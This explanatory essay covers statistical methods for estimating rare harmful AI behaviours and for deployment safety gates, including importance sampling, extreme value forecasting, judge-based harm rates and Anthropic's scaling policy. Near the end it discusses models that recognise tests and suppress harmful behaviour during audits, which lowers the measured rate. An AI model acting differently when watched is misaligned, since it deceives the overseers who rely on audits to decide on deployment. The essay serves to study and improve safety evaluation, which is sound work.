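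They first measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text. They then chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, simple random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the rare token. The other two used extrapolation, which doesn't require finding such inputs. The better extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal state on 65,536 random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states and counts how many would produce the token. QLD assumes that the two parts vary independently.

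Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than always giving the same number. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted their outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates. They did this because many estimates were zero, which would have made the score infinite. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rates couldn't make the same adjustment.

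Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because finding a rare input can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate by treating all strings as equally likely.

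In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, but for the rarest tokens it often found no suitable inputs and estimated zero. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

They also tested a new method based on splitting, which is related to the milestone method. It starts with many internal states and scores each by how close the model is to producing the token. It then discards the lowest-scoring states, replaces them with altered copies of the others, and repeats this until some states produce the token. The estimate is the product of the shares of states kept in each round. These estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered from token to token.

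The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. When errors in either direction counted about equally, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for more, QLD won because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score, for example, penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points, but one ten times too high by only 1.4.

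Splitting could also avoid the milestone method's assumption of a single route, because any path that raises the score counts as progress. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a version called subset simulation, with levels of increasing severity, to models whose internal states the evaluator can't see. If a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, six levels are enough to estimate a rate of one in a million. But the method needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the dangerous behaviour, and for many agent tasks it's unclear what that score would be.

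### Forecasting the worst query

Users may also send far more queries than evaluators can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model responds to each test query with a particular harmful behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict the highest such probability among a much larger set of queries.

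Their method predicts that the logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous test queries.

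They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of extrapolating from the worst ones.

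The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

A similar underestimate affects forecasts of how often a model will succeed given many attempts at a problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an earlier method designed for problems that the model never solved in testing. The method's estimates are consistently too low because it sorts success rates into bins that are wider at the low end.

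For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling full answers took too much compute. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They reworded 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and used 30% of the resulting queries to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the highest risk they estimated for that 70%.

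Their results also show how much the choice of test queries matters. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. These forecasts are valid only if the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two populations differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

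### Checking estimates by brute force

A direct way to test whether any of these methods can be trusted for dangerous capabilities is to compare their estimates with success rates measured by running the complete task many times. So far, such tests have covered either very rare events or realistic agent tasks, but not both. Wu and Hilton's benchmark includes rates down to one in a billion, but only for single tokens from tiny models. Højmark and colleagues tested agents on ten tasks, but only one had a success rate below 20%.

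Measuring a rare rate precisely takes many runs, because the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes. A relative error of 20% requires about 25 successes, which takes about 25,000 runs at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and about half a million at 1 in 20,700. Even the 4.3 billion samples behind the rarest rates in the token benchmark produce only about four successes for each rate, a relative error that Parulekar and Liu put at 48%.

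Researchers could still learn a lot from short, inexpensive agent tasks with success rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They would need to count every success, whichever route the agent took, and record separately whether it passed the milestones in order. They could then measure the bias from assuming one route, as Højmark and colleagues did for more common successes. They could also test the transport assumption by starting some runs from prepared states and others from states the agent reached by itself.

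Showing that a published bound is too low takes far fewer runs than confirming it. If an agent's true success rate were 1 in 2,700, it would succeed three or more times in 1,000 runs only about 0.6% of the time, so three successes would be strong evidence against the bound. Confirming the bound with 95% confidence would take about 8,100 runs with no successes.

When a task is dangerous, evaluators also have to consider what happens if the agent succeeds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during an evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Brute-force tests have the same problem whenever the agent succeeds, so researchers would have to run them in isolated environments or use harmless tasks that require similar skills. If they used harmless tasks, they would also have to assume that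 a method's errors are similar on the dangerous task.

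## What a deployment decision needs from an estimate

A company has to decide whether to release its system even when the estimate is uncertain. A safety gate is a rule that allows deployment only if the estimate is within a set limit. A false clearance happens when the gate passes a system whose true value is over the limit. An estimator's mean squared error doesn't show how often this happens, because the gate depends only on whether the estimate is over the limit.

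### A gate at 1%

Suppose a developer may release a system only if at most 1% of its outputs are harmful. An AI judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (sensitivity 0.9) and 2% of harmless ones (specificity 0.98), so J is 0.88. Assume for now that the evaluator knows these rates exactly. The judge grades 1,000 outputs from a system with a true harm rate of 2%. On average, it flags 18 harmful outputs and 19.6 harmless ones, or 37.6 in total.

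The corrected harm rate is the flagged share minus 0.02, divided by 0.88. It is at most 1% if the judge flags 28 outputs or fewer, which happens about 6% of the time. Clipping can't move an estimate across a limit that lies inside the possible range, so it doesn't affect whether the estimate meets the 1% limit. For example, an estimate of −0.5% becomes 0%, which is still below the limit.

Shrinkage can raise the false-clearance rate. Suppose the evaluator expected a harm rate of 0.2% and averages the corrected estimate with that guess. An estimate of 1.8% then becomes 1.0% and passes, so the gate allows up to 35 flags and the false-clearance rate rises to about 37%. This shrinkage would cut the mean squared error by three quarters if the true harm rate were 0.2%, but it doubles that error for the system with a rate of 2%.

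A stricter gate uses an exact test. The system passes only if a system with a 1% harm rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting as few flags as it did, or fewer. It can therefore get up to 19 flags and still pass.

| Rule | Flags allowed | Chance of clearing at a true rate of 0.2% | Just over 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate, clipped or not | 28 | 92% | 49% | 6% |
| Estimate averaged with 0.2% | 35 | over 99% | 89% | 37% |
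| Exact 95% test | 19 | 32% | 3% | 0.05% |

The 6% looks reassuring only because 2% is well above the limit. A gate that uses the corrected estimate clears about half of the systems that are just over the limit. The exact test avoids this but blocks most systems with a harm rate of 0.2%. Even a system that never causes harm would fail 53% of the time, because the judge raises an average of 20 false alarms per 1,000 harmless outputs.

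### When the judge's specificity is uncertain

Now suppose the evaluator estimated the specificity from 200 harmless examples, of which the judge flagged four. This adds a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points to the corrected harm rate, which is more than the 1% limit. Evaluators commonly add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, as a one-sided 95% margin, and clear the system if the total is at most 1%. The system then passes only with 11 or fewer flags. With 11 flags, the estimate is −1.0%, the margin is 2.0 points and the total is 0.95%.

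If the evaluator clips the −1.0% estimate to zero before adding the margin, no result can pass, because the calibration noise alone requires a margin of 1.85 points. Lee and colleagues add the margin to the unclipped estimate first, then clip the interval to the range 0 to 1.

A pass at −1.0% should still worry the evaluator. The calibration set implies 20 false alarms in 1,000 harmless outputs, and a judge with that error rate would raise 11 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A judge's errors can differ by model, so this judge may raise fewer false alarms on this system than on the calibration examples. If all 11 flags were correct, the harm rate would be about 11/0.9 per 1,000, or 1.2%, which is over the limit, so the system passes only because the evaluator assumes that some of the flags are false alarms.

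The normal margin is also unreliable when there are few flags. Suppose the judge never flags a harmless output. The calibration set then shows no errors, the estimated uncertainty in the specificity is zero, and the gate allows up to five flags. A system with a harm rate of 1% would get five or fewer flags 11.5% of the time, more than twice the intended error rate.

Exact bounds prevent this. The evaluator can calculate a lower limit on the judge's false-alarm rate and an upper limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, each with a 2.5% chance of error. Together they give an upper limit on the harm rate that is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true specificity. If the judge flags none of the 200 harmless examples, this gate allows up to three flags in the 1,000 outputs, and if it flags four, the gate allows up to seven.

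Lee and colleagues add imaginary examples to the data, a simpler fix that keeps the estimated uncertainty above zero. This fix also allows three flags in the first case, but it allows 13 in the second, so it can't replace an exact bound when a false clearance would be serious.

Human labels may be the better choice at such a low limit. If people can grade outputs reliably, about 300 outputs with no harmful ones are enough to clear a system, by the rule of three. A system with a harm rate of 0.2% would pass 55% of the time, compared with 32% for the exact test using 1,000 marks from a judge whose error rates are known exactly. With 473 human labels, the evaluator can allow one harmful output, and the same system would pass 76% of the time.

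### Weighing the costs or fixing the error rate

The exact test uses a fixed error rate of 5%. Decision theory instead derives the cutoff from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a false clearance is r times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable system, and let P be the posterior probability that the harm rate is over the limit. The expected cost of clearing is r × P, and the expected cost of blocking is 1 − P. Clearing is cheaper when

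P < 1/(1 + r).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should clear any system that is more likely than not to be under the limit. If a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the probability that the system is over the limit must be below 5%, which is the same as requiring the 95% credible bound to be under the limit. If it is 99 times as bad, that probability must be below 1%.

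This formula treats a harm rate of 1.1% as just as bad as one of 10%. If the damage is instead proportional to the number of harmful outputs, the expected damage depends only on the posterior mean. A posterior mean of 0.5% implies an expected 50,000 harmful outputs in ten million, however uncertain the estimate is. The developer can compare that damage with the benefits of release, and adding a margin would count the uncertainty twice. This argument doesn't work for catastrophic harms, where one harmful output could do most of the damage.

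The rival rule caps the false-clearance rate. For any true harm rate above the limit, the gate may clear the system at most 5% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues define a valid certificate of an agent's risk this way and allow a third answer, "unresolved", when the evidence is too weak to certify the agent. The rule doesn't need a prior or an estimate of the costs.

The two rules can give very different results at the 1% gate. Suppose the evaluator is sure that the true harm rate is either 0.2% or 2%. A count of about 29 flags is equally likely under either rate, and each additional flag multiplies the odds in favour of 2% by about 1.76. The table again assumes 1,000 outputs and a judge whose error rates are known exactly.

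| Rule | Belief before the evaluation | Flags allowed |
|---|---|---|
| False-clearance rate of at most 5% | not used | 19 |
| False clearance 19 times as costly | all harm rates equally likely | 17 |
| False clearance 19 times as costly | 10% chance of 2%, otherwise 0.2% | 27 |
| False clearance 19 times as costly | 50% chance of 2%, otherwise 0.2% | 23 |
| False clearance 19 times as costly | 90% chance of 2%, otherwise 0.2% | 19 |
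| Equal costs | 50% chance of 2%, otherwise 0.2% | 28 |

An evaluator who considers a false clearance and a false rejection equally bad, and has no idea which of the two rates is right, would use the same cutoff as the corrected-estimate gate. One who considers a false clearance much worse but is fairly confident in the system would allow 27 flags. For a system with a harm rate of 0.2%, that second evaluator and the fixed-rate rule would disagree in more than half of all evaluations, but in less than 1% if each evaluation used 10,000 outputs. For systems close to the limit, it would take more outputs to make disagreement that rare.

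Under the cost-based rule, a developer with a moderate cost ratio who is already confident that a system is safe could clear it without testing. The fixed-rate rule allows even a gate that ignores the data and clears one system in twenty at random. The share of cleared systems that are dangerous also differs from the false-clearance rate, because it depends on how many candidates are dangerous. If nine in ten candidates have a harm rate of 2% and the rest 0.2%, about 37% of the systems that pass the gate based on the corrected estimate will be over the limit. If only one in ten has the 2% rate, under 1% will be.

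When outsiders have to trust a deployment decision, it is better to set a fixed false-clearance rate than to rely on the developer's prior, because the developer wants to release the system. The consequences of a wrong decision should still determine whether that rate is 5% or 0.1%.

### Choosing the best agent

Choosing between systems differs from clearing one for deployment because only the systems' order matters. On four-option questions, the corrected accuracy from complementary labels is 3q − 2, where q is the share of excluded options that the system avoids. Corrected accuracy rises with q, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order. But in an experiment by Yin and colleagues, the two scores led to different results.

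Yin and colleagues used complementary labels with ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for better AI agents. Each program proposes agents, scores them on a set of validation questions and uses the scores to guide further proposals. They ran the searches with q as the score and again with the corrected accuracy. Each time, they took the agent with the best validation score and measured its accuracy (in percent) on separate test questions.

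| Benchmark | Search program | Agent found with q | Agent found with corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | ADAS | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | AFlow | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH (multiple-choice) | ADAS | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| MATH (multiple-choice) | AFlow | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | ADAS | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | AFlow | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the drop on GPQA to noise, because the correction multiplies the variance by nine on four-option questions. But the correction also triples the gap between any two agents, so the gap stays the same size relative to the noise. With the same agents and labels, the corrected and uncorrected scores must have the same winner, apart from ties. The two ADAS searches must therefore have produced different agents or scored them on different answers.

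The size of the scores could be one reason. ADAS shows a language model the earlier agents with their scores and asks it to write a new agent. The model might make bigger changes after seeing an accuracy of 45% than after seeing 82%, even though both numbers represent the same result on four-option questions. A search that favours agents in proportion to their scores would also behave differently when every gap between scores is three times as large.

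Chance could also explain the difference. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so two searches guided by the same score would usually produce different agents. The GPQA searches also used only 88 validation questions. With one complementary label per question, the corrected accuracy of an agent that is right 45% of the time has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With this much noise, either score would often favor an agent that got lucky over a better one.

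The test also adds noise. The 4.8-point gap on GPQA is a difference of about 22 of 458 questions. If the two results were independent, equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. Test noise can't easily explain the 6.2-point gap on Medical Abstracts, but there choosing by the corrected score gave the better agent.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating each search many times with each score. They could also take all the agents from one search and check whether both scores select the same one. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that correcting a score harms a search.

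A correction that preserves rankings can still change which systems pass a gate. On four-option questions, a system with q equal to 0.8 has a corrected accuracy of 40%, so it would pass a gate requiring 70% accuracy on its raw score but fail on its corrected one.

### What Anthropic's rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models. It defines some thresholds in numbers. For example, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy also counts the threshold as reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. If AI capabilities normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace means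 the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year.

But the policy doesn't set a statistical criterion for these thresholds. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed them. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and it promises to explain whether the benefits of its own models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. This is closer to weighing the consequences of a decision than to fixing a false-clearance rate, but the policy doesn't quantify those consequences.

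According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for growth in capabilities between evaluations. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that the evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer. The company's methods couldn't predict it confidently, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

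In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle an unresolved result, because the precaution doesn't require proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

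Recent assessments express uncertainty in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive. Two of its four supporting arguments conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely," and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely." Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent, but much less so if the same mistake could undermine all four.

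In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' safety tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An upper bound also rises when uncertainty grows, even if the best guess stays the same.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Nobody can measure this by sampling 1,000 outputs, so a verbal judgment may be the best available. But "unlikely" could mean a probability of 5% or 30%, and the difference matters a lot if wrongly clearing the model would be catastrophic.

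Models that recognise tests create another source of error, which a statistical margin doesn't cover. The Mythos 5.2 system card reports that 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit showed signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the card gives little information about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

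If a model suppresses harmful behaviour during an audit, the audit could understate the true rate by enough to change a deployment decision. Suppose an audit finds harmful behaviour in 0.6% of transcripts, but the model suppressed all such behaviour in 43% of the transcripts. If it would otherwise have behaved harmfully at the same rate in those transcripts as in the rest, the true rate would be 0.6%/0.57, or about 1.05%, which is over a 1% limit.

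### Choosing the estimator before seeing the data

Choosing an estimator after seeing the data can undo the protection a gate provides. With the 1% gate, 33 flags give a corrected harm rate of 1.5%, which fails, but averaging that with a prior guess of 0.2% gives 0.8%, which passes. An evaluator who uses whichever estimate passes will clear the system whose harm rate is 2% in 37% of cases, the same as if they had always used the more lenient rule. They may believe each time that they had a good reason for their choice.

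Repeating the evaluation has a similar effect. If the developer draws a new sample after each failure, five attempts give the same system a 27% chance of passing the gate based on the corrected estimate. A developer who expects to need several attempts can divide the permitted error between them, for example by allowing a 1% false-clearance rate on each of five tests. Modifying the system slightly after every failure creates the same problem, since one of many unsafe versions may pass by luck.

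Yin and colleagues made this kind of choice in their agent experiment when they compared their method with human-designed agents. They reported whichever of the two scores had performed better, so some of the method's apparent advantage may be luck.

They are more careful about combining ordinary and complementary labels. One of their error bounds applies only if the evaluator fixes the weight on each kind of label in advance or calculates it from separate data. Another holds for every possible weight at once, so the evaluator can choose the weight after seeing the data, but this bound is usually wider.

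Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take a similar approach to milestone tests. An evaluator who changes the acceptance rule after seeing the results must include that choice when calculating the procedure's error rate. But if the evaluator fixes the number of runs at each milestone in advance, one of their methods covers every combination of risk limit and number of deployment attempts simultaneously. After a record with no successes, the evaluator can choose which combination to report without increasing the error rate.

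Fixing everything in advance can also commit evaluators to a bad test. According to Anthropic's update log, the company replaced the autonomy tasks named in its first policy with others it considered better evidence. Evaluators will sometimes discover that a judge misreads a new system's answers, or that an agent can skip a milestone, which makes the planned estimate too low. They shouldn't have to ignore such a problem because they discovered it late.

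Evaluators can add reasons to block a system after seeing the data without increasing the false-clearance rate, because every system that still passes would also have passed the original gate. For example, they might refuse to clear a system with an estimated harm rate of −1% until they have rechecked the judge. A change that makes passing easier could increase the false-clearance rate, so evaluators should test it on fresh data.
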